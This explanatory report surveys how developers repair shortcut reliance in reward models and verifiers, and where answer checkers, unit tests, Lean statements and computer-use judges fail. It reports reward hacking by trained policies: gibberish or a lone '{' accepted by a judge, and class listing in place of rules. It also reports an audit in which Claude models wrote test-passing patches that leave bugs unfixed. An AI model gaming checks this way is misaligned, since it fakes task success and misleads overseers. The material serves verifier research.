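A developer who finds a shortcut in a verifier can change the training data, change the loss, or adjust the finished model. All three approaches have reduced reliance on particular cues, but researchers know much less about how they affect reliance on other cues, or whether the gains last when a policy trains against the repaired verifier.

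### Adding examples that contradict the cue

The most direct fix is to add training examples in which relying on the cue gives the wrong verdict. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork preference data in which neither reply had a given cue, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected reply to include the cue and kept the chosen reply as the preferred one. They added some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and fine-tuned existing reward models on the mixture.

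The reward models' disagreement with the human majority, averaged over five cues, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The gap between how often models and people favoured the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by 3.4 points for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

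Before training on the new pairs, the reward models favoured structure about as often as people did and sycophancy slightly less often, so they had no excess preference to correct. Training on these pairs still made them penalise both cues, because a model can rank every pair correctly by giving the reply with the cue a lower score. Adding the cue to some of the chosen replies might avoid this, since the cue would no longer predict which reply was chosen.

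RRM, a 2024 method, also adds artificial pairs but labels some of them as ties, which teaches the model to ignore a cue rather than penalise it. Lu, Yang and colleagues reran RRM on their own data with a 9-billion-parameter model in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026). Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 85.9% overall and from 82.9% to 91.4% in reasoning, but fell from 89.7% to 81.0% in safety. They changed how RRM handles ties to fit their setup, so the original method might do better or worse.

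Zhao and colleagues added training examples to stop judges from accepting empty responses. They started with the 160,000 graded responses used to train an existing judge, Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of these, they had GPT-4o mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it NO. These sentences typically introduce the solution but contain none of its steps. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples.

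The new judge accepted the ten empty test responses only 0.1% of the time, though none was in its training data. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B accepted them 12.6% of the time. The added examples account for little of that drop, because Multi-sub RM, trained from the same model without them, accepted only 1.1%. The examples helped more clearly on the worst combination of response and benchmark, where acceptance fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Accuracy on real responses changed little, from 95.0% to 94.5% on VerifyBench and from 82.5% to 84.4% on its harder set.

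The repair also worked on blank spaces and punctuation marks, which look nothing like the added sentences. Zhao and colleagues do not establish whether it works on cues near the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work.

### Changing the loss

Another approach is to penalise a reward model for changing its score when only the wording changes. Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, had a language model paraphrase each training reply $y$ into $\tilde{y}$. If $s$ is the human score for the reply, their loss is

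$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

They set $\alpha = 10$. Suppose people gave a reply 4 points, and the model gives the reply 3.9 but its paraphrase only 3.4. The first term is 0.01 and the second is 2.5, so training mainly pushes the model's two scores together. The developer doesn't have to name a cue, but needs a paraphrase of every reply.

The table shows accuracy on the original and transformed versions of RewardBench, in percent.

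| Part of RewardBench | Original, standard training | Original, with penalty | Transformed, standard training | Transformed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The accuracy gap between original and transformed inputs shrank in all four parts, but partly because accuracy on the originals fell. In Chat, the gap shrank by 7.4 points, 3.1 of which came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. In Safety, the model did worse on both versions, perhaps because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

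The penalty also helped with edits the model had never trained on. For edits other than paraphrasing, the average loss of accuracy fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points in Chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 in Reasoning. The loss from paraphrasing rose slightly in Reasoning, from 4.9 to 5.5 points. The penalty therefore seems to have made the model less sensitive to wording in general, not just to paraphrasing.

#### Removing the correlation with listed cues

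PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, requires a list of cues and a way to measure each one. For every batch of training replies, it computes the correlation between the reward and each measured cue $\Phi_j$, and adds the squares to the loss:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \operatorname{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2.$$

A correlation of 0.5 with length adds 0.25 to $R$, and a correlation of 0.1 adds 0.01. Another term requires a slightly larger margin for the chosen reply when the two replies have similar cues, which gives more weight to pairs where the cues don't explain the choice.

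The measured features include length, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, along with GPT-4o's ratings of sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Including helpfulness is hard to justify, because a reward model for chatbots is supposed to reward it. If GPT-4o's ratings are accurate, this part of the penalty works against rewarding helpfulness.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a conventional model from the project that supplied its training data. The correlations between its ratings and length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero, but those cues were on the list used in training. On RM-Bench, PRISM had the highest average among the models compared, 71.0%. On the hard part of that benchmark, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality, it scored 46.9%, below both the 50% expected from guessing and the 53.0% scored by another model of the same size.

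#### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, change how much each pair counts. They use fixed rules to strip formatting, padding and stock phrases from the chosen reply, then measure how much its lead over the rejected reply changes. A pair's sensitivity $s_i$ is the average change, plus a penalty if the rejected reply moves ahead. Its weight in the loss is

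$$w_i = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s_i).$$

If a reply leads by 1.5 points with its headings and by 1.1 without them, the pair has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a weight of 0.6. A change in the lead of 0.9 or more reduces the weight to the minimum of 0.1.

The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, while its accuracy on the easy part stayed at about 91%. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hard part rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The smaller model had scored below chance, as a model following a misleading cue would, and the training method only brought it up to chance.

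The timing of the measurement matters because a model's shortcuts develop during training. When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with no repair. Measuring more often gave steadily better results, but each measurement requires scoring extra versions of the replies.

Reweighting also can't help unless the data include some pairs that the model can rank without the cue. If the chosen reply had the cue in every pair and all the pairs were equally sensitive, the method would reduce every weight by the same factor and leave the best-fitting model unchanged.

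### Repairs that don't name a cue

Two methods from 2026 are designed to isolate the content that a reward model should use, so that developers don't have to list what it should ignore.

Lu and colleagues' method, CARP, asks how well the prompt can be recovered from the reply. They collected 20,000 prompts with four replies each, and trained a small decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the reply. The four replies share a prompt but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to use what they have in common. If $e$ is the decoder's squared error for a reply, the reward model's loss becomes

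$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) + k\,(e_c - e_r)\big).$$

When the prompt is easier to recover from the chosen reply than from the rejected one, $e_c - e_r$ is negative, and the reward model must score the chosen reply higher by a wider margin to reach the same loss. The resulting score is the one ordinary training would produce, minus $k$ times the error.

The decoder's error was lower for a preferred reply than for a longer or more flattering rewrite of it in 87.7% of cases. But it was lower for the preferred reply than for the rejected one in only 48.7% of cases, no better than guessing. The error therefore helps detect padding and flattery but is almost no help in judging which of two real replies is better. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer can have a low error if it stays on topic.

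With the best-performing value of $k$, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Its reasoning score rose by 7.0 points and its Chat Hard score by 5.5, but its safety score fell by 1.5. The safety score of a 2-billion-parameter model fell by 4.2 points. A refusal may contain little of the dangerous request it answers, so the method can wrongly treat it as an irrelevant reply. Lu and colleagues turn the adjustment off in extreme cases to limit this problem.

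Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe CausalRM, which splits a reward model's internal representation in two. One part, $z^c$, is meant to hold what matters for the reward, and the other, $z^{nc}$, is meant to hold everything else. The method combines four pressures:

- The final layer computes the reward from $z^c$ alone.
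- A penalty limits how much information $z^c$ can carry.
- A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so neither part can become empty.
- A second predictor tries to guess the preferred reply from $z^{nc}$, and training adjusts the representation to make it fail.

To test this, Yang and colleagues planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen replies and 20% of the rejected ones in a preference dataset. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of each. Training on the altered data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points, compared with 1.7 for CausalRM. On datasets from other sources, the standard model lost 5.8 points and CausalRM lost 1.1.

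The standard model's accuracy fell further than following the phrase would explain. If the phrase was added independently to the two replies, exactly one reply contains it in 42% of the test pairs. A model that always followed the phrase would get half of these pairs right. If it kept its original accuracy of 70.6% on the other pairs, it would score about 62% overall, but the standard model scored 59.2%. The planted cue may also have slowed the model's learning of real quality, as gradient starvation theory predicts.

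The reason CausalRM resists the cue is less clear. The labels don't show which features people intended, so the model should encode a phrase that predicts them well in $z^c$, especially because the phrase takes little information to represent. The second predictor even discourages the model from storing such a phrase in $z^{nc}$. The result is encouraging for this phrase, but the design doesn't guarantee that the model will keep other cues out of $z^c$.

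### Adjusting a trained model

A trained model may represent the intended property well and still give a cue too much weight in its final layer. In that case, a developer can freeze the other layers and retrain the final one on balanced data. In the earlier example of 1,000 graded answers, the four combinations of phrase and correctness contain 450, 50, 50 and 450 answers. Keeping 50 answers from each combination leaves a balanced set of 200 in which the phrase does not predict correctness.

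This method requires knowing which examples contain the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava identified them with rules that UNMASK had found automatically, and tested the method on classifying comments as toxic or harmless. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identity groups. The lowest of these 16 accuracies rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study that relied on hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

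The same method failed on natural language inference, where retraining BERT's last layer lowered accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the relevant syntactic patterns were too spread out for a new last layer to reweight.

A method that retrained the whole model worked better there. It combines the main model with a simple one that is given only the cues, so the main model gains little by learning what the cues already predict. With extra weight on rare combinations of cue and label, the method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test designed to make the word-overlap rule fail, by 12.6 points to 65.0%. But on toxic comments it did worse than retraining the last layer.

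Most reward models already compute their score with a single linear layer, so retraining that layer on balanced pairs would take little compute. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't try this on a reward model, but the method failed when they used it on language inference. That suggests it might work for a cue like length and fail for one that is hard to separate from the meaning of a reply.

Developers can also edit a reward model's internal activity. Fein and colleagues compared this activity on long and concise correct answers to the same questions, found a direction that separates the two, and used it to adjust the scores. The adjustment reduced an older model's preference for long answers and several newer models' bias against them, without lowering accuracy. The method needs matched examples of the cue but no retraining, much like Sun and colleagues' experiments with switching off formatting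 features.

### Does removing one cue shift reliance to another?

It can, because surface cues tend to occur together. Suppose a model's score depends on length and confidence, both measured in standard deviations, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. If the correlation between the two cues is 0.6 and the developer prevents the model from using length, the best-fitting weight for confidence becomes

$$0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

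The model now relies on confidence as heavily as it once did on length. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, and the overconfident replies that followed their length penalty are an example. They also note that a successful repair, a shift to another cue and an overcorrection can all produce the same scores on the data used to check the repair.

Fine-tuning against several cues at once may reduce reliance on shortcuts. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, reward models improved on length, jargon and vagueness without losing overall quality. A model trained this way can still use any correlated cue that the fine-tuning didn't target.

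A repair can also change the kind of error a verifier makes. On toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava used the cue-only model with two sets of cues, their own and a list of single words. With their own set, the classifier was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones for all eight identity groups. Averaging over both kinds of comment would partly hide this trade-off.

### Does penalising length remove useful detail?

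Some methods subtract points for length regardless of content. Zheng and colleagues do this for process reward models, subtracting $\alpha$ times the number of tokens in a step. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a step of 100 tokens loses 0.1 points whether the tokens are padding or a necessary calculation. They also add a second component that learns to estimate the effect of wordy style and is designed to ignore meaning as far as possible.

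Forcing the correlation with length to zero can have a similar effect. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, and quality has a correlation of $\rho$ with length because good replies often contain more information. With quality $q$ and length $\ell$ both measured in standard deviations, the smallest correction for length that removes the correlation gives

$$r = q - \rho\,\ell.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, a reply that is one standard deviation longer than another of equal quality scores 0.3 points lower. The correction has introduced a length bias into a model that had none. This kind of overcorrection may be why several newer reward models give lower scores to correct but wordy answers.

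Training can reduce a reward model's reliance on length without making the chosen or trained responses worse on average. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between length and score in a standard reward model, reduced it, and trained a policy with the resulting reward model. The policy's scores for reasoning and knowledge didn't suffer. When Lu and colleagues used CARP to pick the best of eight replies, the picks were about 3% shorter than a standard model's and won equally often against GPT-4. These averages could still hide losses on questions that need a long answer, so a developer should check those questions separately.

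### Do the gains survive new cues and policy training?

The studies of reward models tested their repairs in very different ways:

| Repair | What developers must supply | Cues or edits in the tests | Test on a policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Named cues and instructions for rewriting | The same five cues | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Paraphrases | 28 transformations, most unlike paraphrasing | Best of 64 replies, and fine-tuning on those replies |
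| Ye and colleagues | Measurements of each cue | Length, tone and sycophancy | Best of 8, and training on preferences |
| Liu and colleagues | Rules that neutralise cues | Cues covered by the rules | None |
| Lu and colleagues | Several replies to each prompt | Length and drifting off topic | Best of 8 |
| Yang and colleagues | No list of cues | A planted phrase, and length | Reinforcement learning |

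Wu and colleagues' results are the best evidence that a training fix can also work on cues it didn't target. On tests that put the better reply before the question, the paraphrase penalty raised accuracy from 28.2% to 65.8%, even though this edit is not much like paraphrasing. By contrast, the vulnerability detectors that Risse and Böhme trained on edited code regained their performance only when the test used the same kind of edit.

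Wu and colleagues also used their repaired reward model to pick the best of 64 replies. Two language-model judges preferred its picks to a standard reward model's in up to 59% of cases. Picking from 64 replies applies some optimisation pressure, but unlike reinforcement learning, it doesn't let the policy learn to write replies that exploit the reward model.

Yang and colleagues ran that harder test on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's accuracy from 66.9% to 67.8% with a standard reward model and to 74.0% with CausalRM. On problems from other sources, the policy trained with the standard model reached 83.1%, and the one trained with CausalRM reached 89.6%.

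The same experiment shows why accuracy on fixed pairs isn't enough to judge a reward model. InfoRM, an earlier fix that limits how much information the reward model can use, ranked 66.1% of the pairs correctly, close to the standard model's 67.9%. But the policy trained with InfoRM answered only 48.0% of the problems correctly, far below its starting point, and its predicted reward and accuracy diverged sharply.

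Most studies test only the cue they trained against, partly because the same tools work for both training and testing. For example, to remove jargon from the training signal, researchers need a way to recognise jargon or add it to a reply, which they can then reuse in the test. To test another cue, they have to think of one, build new examples and often pay people to judge them. If the test involves reinforcement learning, they also have to train a policy for each reward model and find a source of correct verdicts to compare with the reward.

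General benchmarks can't reliably show whether a training method reduces reliance on shortcuts, because they contain surface cues of their own. Wu and colleagues' repaired model scored lower than the standard model on every part of the original RewardBench but higher on three of the four transformed parts, so a developer using only the original benchmark would have rejected the repair.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a repaired reward model with at least two different policies, using it either to pick the best of several replies or to train the policy, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. To extend this check beyond familiar biases, a second team could plant a cue unknown to the repair's designers in the training data, such as an odd phrase or spacing pattern, then apply the repair and measure how much the model still relied on the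 cue.

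## Do rule-based and executable checks avoid the problem?

A developer can replace the learned verifier with an ordinary program that compares an answer with a known one, runs code on test cases or checks a formal proof. Such a program isn't trained, so it can't learn a shortcut from data, but its rule can still differ from the property the developer wants to check.

### Answer checkers

Programs that compare final answers seldom accept a wrong one, but they reject many right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used checkers on a reasoning model's answers, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. At least 98% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. Average recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics and from 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. One correct answer failed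 because it was written as 45° and the reference answer as π/4. In mathematics, recall was lower for stronger models, which solve more of the complex problems whose answers the rules misjudge.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote about 5,000 reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection is an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of these were different settings of the same program, math-verify, yet they disagreed on about half of the rewrites. With math-verify's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop after the answer could be enough to get it rejected.

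Xin also found a checker that accepts wrong answers. It allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $b$ whenever

$$|a-b| \le 10^{-4}\,|b|.$$

The checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The allowed error is 0.18 for a reference of 1,776, so the checker rejects 1,777, but it is 1 for a reference of 10,000, so the checker accepts 10,001.

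Huang and colleagues tried to recover correct answers that the rules had rejected by having a small language model check every rejection. A policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. They then fine-tuned the language model to judge more accurately, but the result was worse. After about 450 training steps, the policy began to answer with a single "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted. The rules would have rejected both, but the combination accepts an answer if either part does. A different trained verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, did not fail this way in the same setup.

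### Unit tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its behaviour with what the tester expects, so they miss any error that those inputs don't trigger. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports, uses such tests to grade coding agents' patches (code changes). *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the leading agents' previously passing patches, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

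The number of gaps a tester finds depends on how well they search. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug for 49 of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Rajan counted a patch as a success if it behaved differently from the official fix on any tested input, and some of these differences may be harmless. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes.

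Adding tests can create the opposite error, where the tests reject correct code. When Rajan had a language model write tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the official fix.

Tests written by people can also reject correct work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks for training agents. Language models looked for tests that required something the bug report didn't mention, and a task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected an alternative fix that followed the report. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks were faulty. One test relied on a private method that the report never named. In a sample of the remaining audited tasks, 26.1% of the patches that passed the tests broke something that had worked before.

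The faulty tests were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of the tasks a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Training this model on audited tasks instead of original ones of similar difficulty raised its scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference.

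### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it comes closest to an exact test of validity. But the kernel checks the proof of a *formal statement*, which a person or a language model has translated from ordinary mathematics. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched five Lean benchmarks and their variants for faulty statements. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof of the fault. Both totals count a fault once for each variant that contains it.

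Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that looks right can mean something else. Others come from contradictory assumptions. If a theorem assumes both $x > 1$ and $x < 0$, any conclusion follows, including the false equation 37 × 48 = 1,786, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

A formal statement can also be weaker than its author meant. Aristotle, an AI prover, solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by proving a formal version easier than the one he intended. Faulty statements can also lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 problems whose formal statements were unprovable, and neither solved any. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

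Checking whether a formal statement means the same as the original still requires judgement, often by a language model. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known mismatches in a test set, but only 24% of its warnings were right. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about special functions whose assumptions contradicted each other. It had passed as faithful when translated back into ordinary language. The project now has a program that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory.

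### Gaps in a written rule

These errors are not shortcuts in the sense used so far, because a programmer chose the tolerance of one part in 10,000, whereas nobody chooses the cues that a learned verifier relies on. Anyone who reads the code can find the tolerance, and correcting it doesn't risk making the program rely on a correlated cue instead.

A policy in training gets the same reward either way. The earlier checker with the planted "python" error was also a program, and it ruined the policy's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe an unplanted flaw in a benchmark that asks for a general rule for sorting examples into classes. The checker tests only whether the classes are correct, and trained models often listed each example's class instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

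Some gaps do less damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on short programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time and raised the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the results of the two kinds of training differed by only 0.20 points. About half of the suspect programs that earned a reward were wrong, and their share didn't grow over 400 training steps.

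The difference may be that listing the classes works for every question on the logic benchmark, whereas each programming task has its own gaps and needs its own wrong program. This would fit the earlier experiment in which a mistake shared by 64 multiplication problems did more harm than scattered mistakes. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find a trick that works across many test suites.

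### Programs found by search

Writing a good checker for each task takes time, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, automate it. Their system starts from a set of model outputs labelled as right or wrong. A language model writes several small sets of Python functions, each of which checks one thing. The system then picks the most promising set $V$ by the score

$$\text{F1}(V) + \alpha\,E(V) - \beta\,|V| + \gamma\,B(V).$$

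F1 combines precision and recall into one measure of agreement with the labels. $E$ favours sets that the search has rarely tried to improve, $|V|$ is the number of functions, and $B$ is 1 if the set correctly judges more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones. The language model uses examples of the set's errors to write up to three revised versions. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the best F1.

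The final sets had one to six functions, and their F1 was up to 55 points higher than the first drafts'. Checks of logic and internal consistency became more common during the search, while checks for the mere presence of an item became rarer. Format checks were the most common kind at the start, and their share grew too.

Because the search fits programs to labelled examples, it can write shortcuts back into those programs. The best set of programs for competition mathematics compares the final answer with a reference answer, as an ordinary answer checker does, but it also rejects any solution that uses the word "try" 12 or more times. The best set for programming includes a function that checks for the words "probably" and "maybe".

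Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also applied the finished sets to another model's answers to the same problems. One set for judging sequences of function calls fell from an F1 of 85.1 to 49.7, no better than its first draft, while a mathematics set fell only from 80.1 to 74.8. F1 also depends on how many outputs are correct, so these falls don't measure reliance on cues exactly. A developer can read the rule about "try" and delete it, which is an advantage over a reward model. Still, the functions rely on a language model to extract the items they need, such as the final answer, before they run, and that model can make mistakes.

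### A structured judge for computer-use agents

Some tasks are too varied for a fixed program to check. An agent that operates a web browser might have to find and buy a face wash that a magazine recommends, and the evidence of success is scattered over many screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier for such tasks and compares it with two earlier systems, WebVoyager's evaluator and WebJudge, on two sets of recordings labelled by people, one of 140 and one of 106. The table shows how often, in percent, each system accepted a failure and rejected a success.

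| System | Language model | Failures accepted, first set | Successes rejected, first set | Failures accepted, second set | Successes rejected, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

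Much of the fall in false positives came from the newer language model. Switching WebVoyager's evaluator to GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate on the first set from 45% to 10%, though it then rejected far more successful runs. The Universal Verifier's design also helped. When all the systems used GPT-5.2, it accepted 8% of failed runs in the second set, while the other two accepted 26% and 28%. The second set is the fairer test because the designers had used the first to improve their system. The Universal Verifier still rejects nearly a third of successful runs.

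Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their system's gain in agreement with people during development to better rubrics. A language model writes each rubric, a list of separate criteria, from the task alone, so it can't adapt the criteria to what the agent did. The system also rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones for that criterion. When the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the system goes by the screenshot. WebVoyager's evaluator puts all the screenshots into one prompt, where a single important image is easy to miss.

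The program around the model decides the order of these steps and adds up the points, but GPT-5.2 writes the criteria, interprets the screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. The design limits the influence of one likely cue, the agent's claim of success. Rosset and colleagues tested the design on recordings but did not train a policy against it, so it is unknown whether an agent could learn to produce screenshots that mislead GPT-5.2.

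### Tasks that no program can check

Rule-based and executable checks cannot decide whether a reply is helpful or an argument is good. A script can confirm that an essay's quotations occur in its sources and that its percentages add up, but not that the evidence supports the conclusion. Gupta and Joshi note that developers turn to rubrics and language-model judges as they extend automatic rewards to medicine and open-ended writing. But a rubric's criteria may be wrong, and a judge that applies each of them correctly can then still reward a bad essay.

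People's verdicts are an uncertain standard too. In the second set of browser recordings, annotators' agreement on whether the agent had succeeded was only 0.53 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators would probably agree even less about the quality of an argument. A tester can still run invariance tests on a judge, such as checking whether its score changes after adding headings or an apology to an argument, because these tests don't require knowing the correct score.
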